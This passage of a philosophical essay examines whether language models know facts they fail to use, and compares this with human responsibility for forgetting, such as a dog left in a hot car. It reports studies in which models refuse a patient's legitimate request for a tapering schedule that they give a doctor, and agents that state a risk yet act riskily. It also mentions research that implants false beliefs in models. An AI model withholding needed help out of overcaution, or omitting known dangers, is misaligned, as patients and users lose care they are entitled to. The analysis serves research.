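Knowledge still has to be true, so a model can believe an implanted falsehood but can't know it. But as Spectre notes, Lewis's theory seems to allow a person to know something and believe the opposite. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity may have believed that law in one fragment and known the true one in another.

### Four standards for an internal belief

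Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. A researcher can measure how confident a person is by offering them bets for money, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. They set four standards for such a state, which it can meet to varying degrees.

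Accuracy requires the state to be right about subjects on which training should have given the model true beliefs. Otherwise, the state couldn't help to explain the model's success. But a probe can pass this test by detecting something else that correlates with truth in the test material, such as what most people in the West believe. Herrmann and Levinstein found that some probes with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent when the material also included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

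Coherence requires the state to treat different wordings of a claim alike and to respect logic, at least roughly. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should also handle combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence alone is not enough, because a state that tracks what most people in the West believe may be roughly coherent too.

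Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work in every subject, whether the claims are about cities or numbers. Use requires that the state guide what the model does. *Functional Emotion Without Character*, a 2026 paper that applies the four standards to claims about emotions in models, explains that researchers can test for use by altering the state.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes on the internal state that passes from layer to layer, and on single attention heads, the components that move information between words. Large models distinguished truth from falsehood well, and shifting their internal activity along a direction found by a probe reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that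 worked across subjects, and the results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

This is good evidence that large models have something like a general marker for truth, but it doesn't settle whether a model believes a particular fact that it fails to recall. The marker may correctly classify the statement that Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son as true, yet not help the model name him when asked who her son is.

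The standard of use can also give different results for different internal states. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that pushing a model towards treating its answer as correct made it less likely to retract the answer, while pushing it the other way made retraction much more likely. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 29 wrong answers from a model called Minerva-7B. One method of reading the internal state detected the right answer in 25 of these cases, and a linear probe detected it in 14. Removing the direction that the probe relied on restored none of the 25 suppressed answers and changed the output in only three cases, no more than removing the direction for an unrelated word. Removing the direction for the wrong answer restored the right one in 11 cases. Minerva seems to have had some of the right answers available but suppressed by stronger wrong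 ones, while the probe was reading something that the model hardly used.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, and in the process humans came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise represent what is true because this helps it predict text. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs. In another paper, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that whether they do is an empirical question, and accept that the answer may be no.

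Other sceptics think that belief requires contact with the world, so that an agent can find out when it is wrong. Some also doubt that a model's words refer to anything. Herrmann and Levinstein describe two replies from defenders. Some argue that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker, and that this allows a model's words to refer. Others hold that an internal state gets its meaning from its role among the system's other states, and that a model's states could have such roles even if the model has no body.

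Anyone arguing that models have beliefs has to show that models represent the world and that these representations dispose them to act. Some philosophers think an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, while others require the right causal connection to it, a shared structure or the function of indicating it. Defenders of belief in models claim that models meet the main conditions of all these accounts, and they can cite experiments in which researchers read the positions of the pieces in a game of Othello from a model's internal activity.

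According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder don't take a position on whether interpretationism is true, but their results support the claim that the most capable models meet this standard. Critics object that models choose differently when someone rewords a problem, act against what they say and give probabilities that break the laws of probability. Smolin and Wilder answer that people do all of these things too. The rival view, representationalism, also requires that the right internal states produce the actions.

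David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief" so that people can discuss what a model's internal states do without first deciding whether they are real beliefs. Using the term doesn't resolve the conflict between the other rules, because it leaves open whether one fragment is enough for a quasi-belief.

### Five cases compared

The table applies the rules to Jack and to four examples from the research on models.

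| Case | Any-fragment rule | Enough-dispositions rule | Relative to a purpose | Herrmann and Levinstein's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack: the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden | knows | probably believes | knows for delivering letters, not for greeting her | designed for models |
| One-direction recall: Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise | knows | in between | knows when given his name, not when given hers | coherent only if both wordings register as true |
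| Uncombined facts: Russ's spouse was born in Showing | knows if one fragment contains both facts | doesn't believe until it reasons in writing | knows when reasoning in writing, not when answering at once | coherent only if the conclusion registers as true |
| Implanted falsehood: cakes bake at 450°F | believes | believes | believes for most purposes tested | a false belief, if the state guides behaviour |
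| Hidden answer: Volvo Buses makes the B58 | knows only if the answer guides some behaviour | doesn't believe | doesn't know for naming the maker | no evidence of use |

Someone who denies that models have beliefs or knowledge would answer no in the last four rows.

The rules give the most similar results for the implanted claim, because the model used it so widely. The results would differ if researchers had implanted the claim by editing a single statement. The edited model might give the new temperature when asked but not use it in related tasks, which would satisfy the any-fragment rule but not the enough-dispositions rule.

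The views disagree more sharply about one-direction recall. In a possible-worlds model, "Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother" and "Cruise is Pfeiffer's child" are the same proposition because they are true in the same worlds. Under the any-fragment rule, a model that can name Cruise's mother therefore already knows what it needs to name her child. This is hard to accept for the fine-tuned GPT-3, which did no better than chance when questions were reversed.

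The uncombined facts are an even greater problem for the any-fragment rule. When a model fails to combine two premises in its prompt, the rule implies that it still knows the conclusion, as long as both premises are in one fragment. The enough-dispositions rule doesn't imply this, because a model that can't state a conclusion or act on it has little of the behaviour we expect from a believer.

The any-fragment rule is better for deciding whether a model needs to learn a fact, and the enough-dispositions rule is better for deciding whether to rely on the model to use it. Saying that the model "knows" the fact doesn't make clear which rule we mean. It also leaves out how often the model succeeds, and whether a reminder, a different wording or written reasoning would help when it fails. For example, anyone told only that the small model knew the capitals of the invented countries would have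 expected it to give them however the question was worded.

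## The dog forgotten in a hot car

Alessandra drives to collect her children from school and takes the family dog, Sheba. It is a very hot day, but the pick-up has never taken long, so she leaves Sheba in the van. At the school she finds a dispute about misbehaviour and a badly judged punishment, and spends several hours sorting it out. When she gets back to the van, Sheba is unconscious from the heat. The philosopher George Sher tells this story in his book *Who Knew?* (2009).

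Alessandra knew that Sheba was in the van and that a parked van heats up quickly, and she could tell that the dispute would take a while. If anyone had asked where the dog was, she would have run to the car park. She would have been ignorant if her husband had put Sheba in the van without telling her, and she would have done wrong knowingly if she had thought of Sheba and decided to finish the argument first. Philosophers call her lapse an unwitting omission, because she failed to do something she should have done and did not realize it at the time. It resembles the lapse in the power cut, except that another creature suffered for it.

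Nelkin and Rickless (2017) explain in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* that such cases are difficult because we commonly hold many of these people responsible, even though they seem unaware of what they are failing to do and unable to control it. Anyone who thinks responsibility requires awareness and control must therefore either excuse Alessandra for forgetting the dog or show that she had both earlier.

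### Looking for an earlier fault

Suppose a lifeguard leaves a training session early to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the part about reviving infants, and an infant later dies because she uses the wrong procedure. She doesn't know at the time that the procedure is wrong, but her ignorance is her own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith called an act like leaving early a "benighting act", because it causes the person's later ignorance. Tracing means basing blame for a present failure on an earlier fault.

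Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that blame for acting in ignorance always depends on an earlier fault. On their view, ignorance excuses people unless they are to blame for the ignorance, and they are to blame for it only if it resulted from something else they were to blame for. If they did that earlier thing in ignorance too, the same condition applies to it. The chain of blame must therefore start with an act that the person knew was wrong at the time. Such acts are hard to identify, so Rosen concluded that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

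The most obvious thing to blame Alessandra for is her decision to leave Sheba in the van, but she expected to be back in a few minutes. King (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, notes that forgetting a dog in a hot car is worse than deciding to bring the dog along on a hot day. If all of Alessandra's blame comes from her decision, she seems to get too little blame.

Simkulet's *In Control* (2014) replies to an article in which Sher described nine such cases, and argues that the people in all nine had a morally relevant kind of control over what they did. A defender of tracing could also say that nobody should leave a dog in a hot van even for five minutes. On that view, Alessandra is no more to blame than any other owner who does this and gets back in time, but most people would judge her more harshly.

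### What the lapse says about her

Angela Smith begins an influential article on responsibility for attitudes by describing how she forgot a close friend's birthday. She did not choose to forget it, but she thinks her friend could reasonably criticise her, because what we notice and remember often reflects what we judge to be important. On this account, we can be responsible for a lapse we could not control at the time if it shows how much we care.

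The account explains blame for forgetting a birthday better than blame for forgetting a dog in a hot car. A forgotten birthday hurts a friend because the friend takes it as a sign that they don't matter much, whereas the heat harms Sheba however Alessandra feels about her. If Alessandra loves Sheba dearly and forgot her only because of the dispute, the lapse reveals nothing bad about what she cares about, and a theory that bases blame on caring should excuse her.

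Sher also connects the lapse to the person, but he doesn't require it to reveal a lack of care. In his account, people are responsible for what is wrong with an act if they are aware of it when they act, or if they have evidence of it and fail to recognise it. In the second case, the failure must fall below a standard that applies to them and result from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Who Knew?* describes this as a disjunctive condition. Alessandra may have forgotten Sheba because she is devoted to her children and quick to defend them. Sher would still attribute the lapse to her, even though these are good traits.

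Sher calls the opposing position the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of. According to a review at Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, he thinks this view gets its appeal from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. Alessandra can't consider a fact she has forgotten when she makes her decision. But other people judge her from the outside and afterwards, and she can judge herself in the same way. Sher answers the complaint that this is unfair by arguing that moral demands constantly influence people who are not conscious of them.

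That answer shows that people can respond to a demand without thinking about it, but not that Alessandra could have done so that afternoon. The appeal to character also excludes few lapses, because almost any lapse has some cause in a person's traits, if only a tendency to become absorbed in things. Whether a lapse is blameworthy or innocent therefore depends mostly on the standard.

### A capacity she did not use

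In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke describes a man called Bob who is watching television when his eight-year-old son offers to walk the dog alone. Bob is pleased that the boy has asked to do a chore, and agrees. He doesn't think of the dog's past aggression towards other dogs, and on the walk it bites a neighbour and her dog. Clarke holds that Bob is to blame even though he cares about his neighbours as much as he should. Bob had the information and a normal capacity to use it when making decisions, and nothing interfered with that capacity.

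Clarke's account rests on the idea that we own what our capacities do. We take credit for remembering an appointment even though we don't choose to have it come to mind, so we should accept the failures as ours too. Exhaustion, drugs and stress can at least partly excuse a failure because they weaken a capacity or prevent a person from using it. Clarke does not think every failure deserves moral blame. A careful, well-meaning person who drops a vase has only made an error of performance, whereas Bob's mistake is, in Clarke's view, a failure of rationality.

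Rosen and others object that such a lapse is a glitch in a process the person does not control. Clarke replies that the same objection would excuse people we readily blame. He borrows a case from Alisabeth Ayars in which Marie, an experienced engineer, has clear evidence that she should close a bridge during a stress test. She misjudges the risk and leaves the bridge open, and it collapses, killing a pedestrian. Her judgement is not under her direct control either, and it is usually good.

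Ayars can blame Marie and still deny that someone who forgets is blameworthy, because she thinks blame requires the failure of a rational capacity, such as weighing evidence. Marie weighed the evidence badly, whereas Alessandra never considered whether to check on Sheba. Clarke replies that even if memory is not itself a rational capacity, failing to carry out one's own plan at the right moment is a failure of rationality.

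Neil Levy denies that an unused capacity is enough for responsibility. He holds that responsibility depends, directly or indirectly, on consciousness, because only conscious information is widely available in the mind. People can weigh such information against everything else they believe and value, so what they do expresses their attitudes and is under their control. While Alessandra was dealing with the school, the information that Sheba was in the car was not widely available in her mind, so her staying there expressed no attitude towards leaving a dog in the heat.

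Levy has to explain why so many people would blame her anyway. According to Clarke, Levy suggests that blame evolved to pick out people who are likely to cheat in cooperative ventures, and that harm can trigger it even when the person meant well. Clarke accepts neither the explanation nor the lesson Levy draws from it. He argues that even if blame did evolve for that purpose, we do nothing wrong by using a capacity for something else, so we can't infer whom we ought to blame from how blame evolved.

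### Having the fact and being able to use it

An access table for Alessandra's afternoon would show that she can access what she knows about Sheba and the van when asked about the dog, but not while arguing with the school. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which a person is consciously considering, from dispositional beliefs, which would come to mind under certain conditions. Her belief about Sheba was dispositional, and the table specifies the conditions under which it would come to mind.

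Under the any-fragment rule, Alessandra knew throughout the afternoon that Sheba was in the van, which counts against her because she can't truthfully say she didn't know. We often excuse ignorance when finding out would have taken too much effort, such as searching the car for stray animals before every errand, but Alessandra already had the information. Expecting her to remember it seems fair because she had done everything else that protecting Sheba required.

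The same table also supports an excuse for Alessandra. A driver who is going too fast can decide to slow down, but Alessandra couldn't decide to remember Sheba, because to do so she would already have had to be thinking of Sheba. Something else had to remind her. People often fail in this way even when they are trying to use what they know, as in the experiments where students needed a hint to apply a story they had read minutes earlier. If most attentive owners would have forgotten Sheba in the same situation, it would be hard to say that Alessandra fell below a reasonable standard.

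Fragmentation therefore shows where Clarke and Levy disagree, but doesn't settle which of them is right. Both can accept that she had the information and wasn't using it. Clarke thinks having it, together with a normal capacity to recall it, is enough for blame, while Levy thinks she is to blame only if it was available to her at the time.

Egan leaves open whether calling up the wrong information is a failure of rationality. He thinks it is generally better for information to be available for more purposes, but notes that counting the fragments that contain it would not measure this availability well. Alessandra needed the right information at one particular moment. She had left Sheba in the van because she expected to be quick, so she needed to reconsider when she realised she would take longer. Elga and Rayo's decision rule would miss her failure to do so, as it would miss Egan's forgotten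 promise to collect his children.

Egan is also unsure whether criticism of such a mistake would concern how people act or how they manage their beliefs. Clarke's position implies that Alessandra was irrational, which is plausible in her case. Someone who can't recall the capital of Oregon only has a poor memory for capitals, but Alessandra had a plan that depended on a short visit, and part of acting rationally is noticing when a plan's assumption turns out to be false.

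A person can be irrational without deserving moral blame. Gunnar Björnsson points out that we can criticise people for failing to remember something or to solve a puzzle, much as we criticise a lack of skill, without thinking that they should feel guilty. Clarke replies that the people in his cases killed or seriously injured someone, rather than failing a mathematics quiz. That harm explains why we take these lapses seriously, but it can't by itself show that Alessandra's mistake was a moral one. If clouds had covered the sun that afternoon, she would have made the same mistake and Sheba would have been fine.

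### How people judge forgetting

Some philosophers who base blame on caring try to explain away the common judgement that forgetful people are blameworthy. Matthew Talbert suggests that we are so alert to disrespect that we see it even where there is none. If he is right, we would expect people to blame less when they know that the forgetful person cared.

In *Responsibility for Forgetting* (2019), Murray, Murray and colleagues ran three online studies in which participants read about Randy, a man who forgets to do something he had planned. In the first two studies, he promises to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake, receives a phone call, and drives past the shop. In the third, a call distracts him from submitting a travel form before a deadline. Each participant read one of four versions, in which Randy cared either a lot or very little about the task and the call was either very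 stressful or mildly distracting. In the third study, he heard either that his father was in hospital with chest pain or that his brother couldn't come to a football match.

The table shows how much of the variation in blame each factor accounted for, after setting aside what the other factor accounted for.

| Study | Participants analysed | Stress | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cake ingredients | 281 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
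| 2: cake ingredients, clearer story | 399 | 15.2% | 3.4% |
| 3: travel form | 387 | 36.0% | 0.3% |

People blamed Randy less when he was under heavy stress. In the first two studies they also blamed him slightly less when he cared more, but in the third this effect was too small to distinguish from chance. On average, participants held him at least somewhat responsible. In the second and third studies, the researchers also asked how much Randy cared, and participants' answers generally matched the story they had read. People blamed Randy without imagining that he was indifferent, which counts against Talbert's suggestion.

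Murray and colleagues take the results to favour capacity accounts, because stress makes it harder for people to use their capacities. They consider the objection that stress also reveals what someone cares about. Participants may have excused a man who forgot a form because his father was ill, since he was right to care more about his father. They reply that if participants were judging what Randy cared about, his concern for the task itself should have had more effect on their judgments. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because caring about a sick father may excuse a lapse in a way that caring about a form does not. The worst outcomes in the studies were also only a missing cake or a missed conference, so the results don't show how people would judge a lapse that caused a death.

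In seven experiments with 6,181 participants, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026, *Forgetting and blame*) found that people who excused a failure by saying they forgot usually received more blame than they would have otherwise, because participants thought the person could and should have prevented it. Forgetting did reduce blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder. Alessandra didn't try to remember, so most people would probably not accept "I forgot" from her. The experiments show which excuses people accept, but people might be wrong about how preventable a lapse was.

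### Forgetting as a crime

Parents sometimes forget children in cars, as Alessandra forgot Sheba, and when a child dies, prosecutors must decide whether to treat the death as a crime. Gene Weingarten's *Fatal Distraction* (2009), a newspaper report on such deaths, found that American authorities brought serious charges in about 60 per cent of cases, although the facts in the other cases were essentially the same.

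*Wakesha Ives v. The State of Texas*, a court opinion published on FindLaw, concerns a teacher who drove to work in May 2013 with her five-month-old daughter asleep in the back. She had slept badly, was under stress at work and had high blood pressure. She usually kept the baby's bag at the front of the car, but that morning her husband had loaded the car and put it in the back. After dropping off an older child, she stopped for breakfast and drove straight to school. She found her daughter dead that afternoon. A psychologist testified that people on a familiar route can slip into habit, and that without the bag in front she had lost a cue that the baby was still with her.

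The jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. In Texas, this requires that the defendant failed to notice a serious risk, and that this failure was a gross departure from the care an ordinary person would take. The state argued that forgetting a baby in a car always meets this requirement. The appeal court disagreed and acquitted her, holding that blame depends on how the parent came to leave the child. It contrasted her with a driver whose trailer came loose and killed someone after he used a hitch he knew was faulty and no safety chain. It did not accept that the psychologist's theory alone cleared her, since the jury was free to reject it. The court's reasoning is close to tracing, because it looked for a serious fault in what led up to the lapse.

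In *Gwinnett baby hot car death was a horrible tragedy*, Covey (2026) opposes all homicide charges for such lapses. He was writing about a Georgia mother charged with second-degree murder after her baby died in her car. He argues that criminal negligence usually involves someone who knows the facts that create a danger but overlooks the danger. A gun owner, for example, may know that he left his guns unlocked but never think that a child could reach them. A parent who forgets is unaware of the fact that creates the danger, and the threat of prison can't deter something nobody decides to do.

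Covey's contrast depends on what it means to be unaware of a fact. If a stored belief counts as awareness, the parent was aware that the child was in the car, just as the gun owner was aware of the guns. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak raised this problem in a 2011 article on forgetting. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes recklessness, which is consciously disregarding a serious risk, from negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have been aware of. Husak proposed treating awareness as a kind of belief, and people don't stop believing something just because they stop thinking about it. A parent who has forgotten the child might then count as reckless, the more serious charge. He concluded that the line between recklessness and negligence is blurred, and that we are likely to be confused about when the law punishes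 negligence.

Critics can reply that nobody consciously disregards a risk that isn't on their mind, whatever they still believe. This seems right, and it is a reason not to apply the any-fragment rule in criminal law, since the rule would group Alessandra with an owner who thought of the dog and went shopping anyway.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan go further than Covey and argue that negligence should not be a crime at all. In their example, two parents leave a small child in a running bath while they greet their dinner guests, then forget, and the child drowns. Alexander and Ferzan hold that the parents are not culpable because they had no control once they had forgotten the bath. David Dolinko objects that if he forgot a lunch with his wife and told her he had had no power to remember it, she would think he was making a bad joke. H. L. A. Hart had proposed a middle course that asks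 first whether the accused failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether this particular person could have taken them. Exhaustion and illness, as in the Texas case, matter to the second question.

### A cue, a reminder and an earlier lapse

Small changes to Alessandra's story would affect how much she is to blame. Suppose she had held Sheba's lead throughout the meeting. Clarke could judge her more harshly, because a cue makes remembering easier. Levy would still excuse her if the lead failed to bring Sheba to mind, however obvious it was. For those who base blame on caring, missing such an obvious cue might be weak evidence that Sheba mattered less to her than she thought. Murray and colleagues report a case of Chandra Sripada's in which a grandmother hears someone mention the date at a card game and still doesn't remember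 her grandson's birthday. Sripada, who bases responsibility on what people care about, thinks she is not responsible. *Vigilance and Control* describes a man who forgets to buy bourbon although his usual route takes him right past the shop, and treats him as open to criticism.

Suppose Alessandra could easily have set an alarm on her phone before leaving the van. *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018) points out that people can sometimes control whether they forget, for example by setting a reminder. This helps an account based on tracing, because she was still thinking of Sheba when she left the van and could have protected her with almost no effort. She could reply that she had no reason to expect a delay, but a small risk adds up over many trips. If she forgot the dog on one trip in 10,000 and made 200 trips a year (invented numbers), she would have about an 18 per cent chance of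 forgetting at least once in ten years. Egan notes that it can be best to act as if a predator were near even when the evidence suggests otherwise, since a false alarm is far less bad than being eaten. An unnecessary walk to the van is also only a minor inconvenience. If Alessandra had set the alarm and her phone had then failed, she would have a much better excuse.

Finally, suppose that Alessandra had also forgotten Sheba in the van a month earlier, on a cool day when no harm was done. She would then know that she is prone to such lapses, so leaving Sheba without a reminder would be a more serious fault than in the original story. This would largely answer King's objection that the earlier decision is too minor to account for the blame. On Clarke's account, a single lapse is compatible with a normal capacity to remember, but if Alessandra kept forgetting, we might start to doubt that she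 had the capacity. She would then be less to blame for each lapse, but more to blame for doing nothing about them. Levy could agree that she would be more to blame for doing nothing, provided that she was thinking of her record when she parked. But people can forget that they are forgetful, and if she had, a defender of tracing would have to look for an earlier fault.

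## A model that knows of a danger and leaves it out

Suppose a nurse asks a clinic's AI assistant whether warfarin, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot, is safe to take with ibuprofen, a common painkiller. The assistant correctly answers that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. Later, in a new conversation, the nurse pastes in the notes of a patient with a painful knee and asks for a plan to manage the pain. The notes list warfarin among the patient's medicines, but the assistant recommends ibuprofen three times a day and doesn't mention bleeding.

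| Elicitation condition | Information accessible to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin |
| Someone asks for a pain plan for a patient whose list includes warfarin | How well ibuprofen relieves pain and how much to give |

The case is hypothetical, but the first row is realistic. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* reports that models can identify and explain the risks of drug combinations, including over-the-counter medicines taken with long-term treatments. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling* (Erkan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), surgeons rated two models' answers to 40 patients' questions about warfarin. For scientific adequacy, ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.38 out of 5 and Gemini 4.17.

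### What would have corrected the plan

The assistant's answer to the direct question shows that it had the fact, unless it warns against every drug with warfarin. The nurse could check this by asking about paracetamol, which doctors often prescribe to people on warfarin.

The prompt listed the patient's warfarin, but the information about its interaction with ibuprofen was only in the model's weights. If the clinic adds its warfarin guideline to the prompt and the model stops recommending ibuprofen, it probably had trouble recalling the interaction. If it still recommends ibuprofen, recall was not the only problem.

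The assistant may also have had to write the plan immediately. A chance to reason first might have corrected the plan but, as with the Louvre visit, the assistant could have written a page of reasoning about knees without looking at the list of medicines. In that case, a general instruction to check for interactions might be enough. That instruction doesn't mention ibuprofen or bleeding, so if it corrected the plan, it would have worked like the hint in the tumour problem.

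But suppose the assistant had written in its reasoning that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, and then recommended ibuprofen anyway. It would already have connected the two facts, so telling it to check for interactions would not help. A doctor might sometimes have a good reason to accept the risk, but would be expected to give the reason and arrange to monitor the patient.

### Stating a risk, spotting it and avoiding it

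Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this kind of gap in agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or file systems. They started with 328 simulated situations in which an agent had done something risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered.

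The researchers made three tests from each situation. In the first, the model read a short description of the situation and the action, then said whether the action was risky. In the second, it judged the full record of what the agent did. In the third, the researchers put the model in the agent's place just before the risky step and let it continue. Another language model scored the result, and only the highest safety score counted as a pass.

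The researchers then repeated the third test with two kinds of help. One was a prompt with general safety guidelines. The other was a check in which the same model summarised the proposed action in general terms, looked for risks and sent the action back if it found any. The table gives the pass rates for four of the models.

| Model | States the risk | Spots it in a record | Avoids it in action | Avoids it with a safety prompt | Avoids it with a check |
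|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 53.6 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 45.4 |

These models are now old, and the design exaggerates the gap in two ways. The researchers chose the situations because an agent had already acted riskily in them, so Claude 3.5 would avoid risks more than 18.3 per cent of the time in ordinary use. The first two tests also contained no safe actions, so a model that called everything risky would have got a perfect score on both. These limitations don't easily explain the effect of the safety prompt. Its general guidelines probably taught the models little about deleting files, yet they tripled Claude 3.5's pass rate, which suggests that in many of its failures the model didn't use knowledge it already had.

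Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, found a similar gap in simulated kitchens with hazards such as a phone in the sink. Eleven models had to identify the hazard in one task, and in another had to deal with the hazard before doing a household chore. The models had difficulty seeing the hazards, so the researchers also gave them a written description of the scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro then identified 92.5 per cent of hazards but dealt with only 60.1 per cent. It identified and dealt with every fire hazard, but it dealt with only 28.6 per cent of unsanitary conditions despite identifying 92.9 per cent. The researchers tested this model on only 100 examples because of the cost. Giving the two tasks to separate agents helped only slightly, so a reminder that a hazard exists may not be enough.

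### Harmful omissions in medicine

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested language models on 100 cases adapted from real ones in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other doctors rated thousands of possible actions, including how much harm would follow from leaving out a necessary one. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. However, the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. The researchers also didn't ask the models separately about the missing actions, so the results don't show whether a model that left out a necessary blood test knew the patient needed it.

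Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RxSafeBench*, tested something closer to the warfarin case. They had eight models read simulated consultations and choose one of three drugs. One was safe and effective, one was unrelated to the patient's symptoms, and one treated the symptoms but carried a risk mentioned or implied in the conversation. When the risk was an interaction with another drug, the models chose correctly 28 per cent of the time on average, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so 38 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, so the lower average suggests that the models tended to pick the drug that suited the illness and overlook the interaction. But this study, too, did not establish whether the models knew about the interactions.

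In *IatroBench*, David Gringras (2026) tried to distinguish knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it withholds by presenting matching cases as a patient's question and as a doctor's. In one case, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, for three years and has ten days of pills left. Their psychiatrist has retired and their GP won't prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a dose-reduction schedule in all five graded replies to the patient, but gave one in all five replies to a psychiatrist.

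Opus warned the patient about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but it left out the schedule and said that it was doing so. It had connected the facts, so an instruction to check for dangers would not change the omission. Across five models, replies to patients scored 68.9 per cent for including important actions that conflicted with the models' safety training, compared with 82 per cent for replies to doctors. For other important actions, the scores were almost equal. However, the paired questions differed in wording and detail as well as in who was asking. The judges also disagreed about individual models. On a scale from 0 to 4, Opus's omissions were 0.65 points worse for patients than for doctors when Opus did the scoring, but only 0.06 points worse when Gemini did.

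*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports that models working with retrieved documents can detect a danger and still give unsafe answers, and that changing the prompt did not close this gap.

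In other cases, the danger appears only in the model's internal activity. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom were in danger from causes such as drug interactions. The model's answers flagged 65 of these. A probe of its internal activity did far better, ranking a dangerous case above a harmless one about 98 per cent of the time. But a doctor had written 132 of the dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages about patients, so the probe may partly have detected the style of writing. The researchers also tried to correct the model by changing its internal activity. Their most successful method corrected 19 of the 79 missed dangers but made four correct answers wrong.

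### Applying the accounts of blame

Suppose the nurse follows the assistant's plan and the patient has a serious bleed. On a tracing account, the assistant is to blame only if it was at fault earlier. It might have been at fault if it had written that it would check the medicines later and never did. In the original case, it had done nothing relevant before the nurse's request. Any tendency to overlook lists of medicines came from its training, so tracing leads to the people who trained it.

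On accounts that base blame on caring, the assistant's blame depends on whether the omission reflects what it treats as important. One omission is little evidence of this, but researchers could vary how dangerous the interaction was and see when the plan changed, much as Freedman and Toni estimated the importance of a drug's safety from a model's choices. If even the most dangerous interactions made no difference, the assistant would behave like someone who didn't care about patients. But it could have learned this behaviour without caring about anything. Gringras suggests that training may penalise harmful statements heavily and harmful omissions hardly at all, so that leaving things out becomes the best strategy. He compares this with doctors who order unnecessary tests because they fear lawsuits.

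Sher's appeal to character excludes even fewer lapses in a model than in a person, because almost everything a model writes comes from dispositions it acquired in training. His verdict would therefore depend on the standard the assistant had to meet. But Sher's standards are for people, and we would need a reason to apply them to a model.

On Clarke's account, it matters whether the assistant had a normal capacity to use what it knew. If it noticed the interaction in 95 out of 100 similar plans, we could say it had the capacity and failed to use it this time. If it noticed only five, it would be more dangerous but less to blame. Having to answer without reasoning might partly excuse it, as exhaustion or stress can excuse a person. These comparisons show only that the assistant's failure could resemble a human lapse. Clarke also claims that such a lapse can deserve moral blame, but that claim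 is about people who are already responsible for what they do.

### Information that is widely available in a model

For Levy, what matters is whether the information was widely available in the assistant at the time. This is easier to investigate in a model than in a person. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for information that a model can both report and reason with. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace they can all read.

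The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, finds the pattern of internal activity that makes a model more likely to write a given word or piece of a word, either immediately or later. It averages this effect over a thousand texts to find what the model is generally disposed to say. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once. The model can report them, keep them active when told to, and use them for different tasks. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

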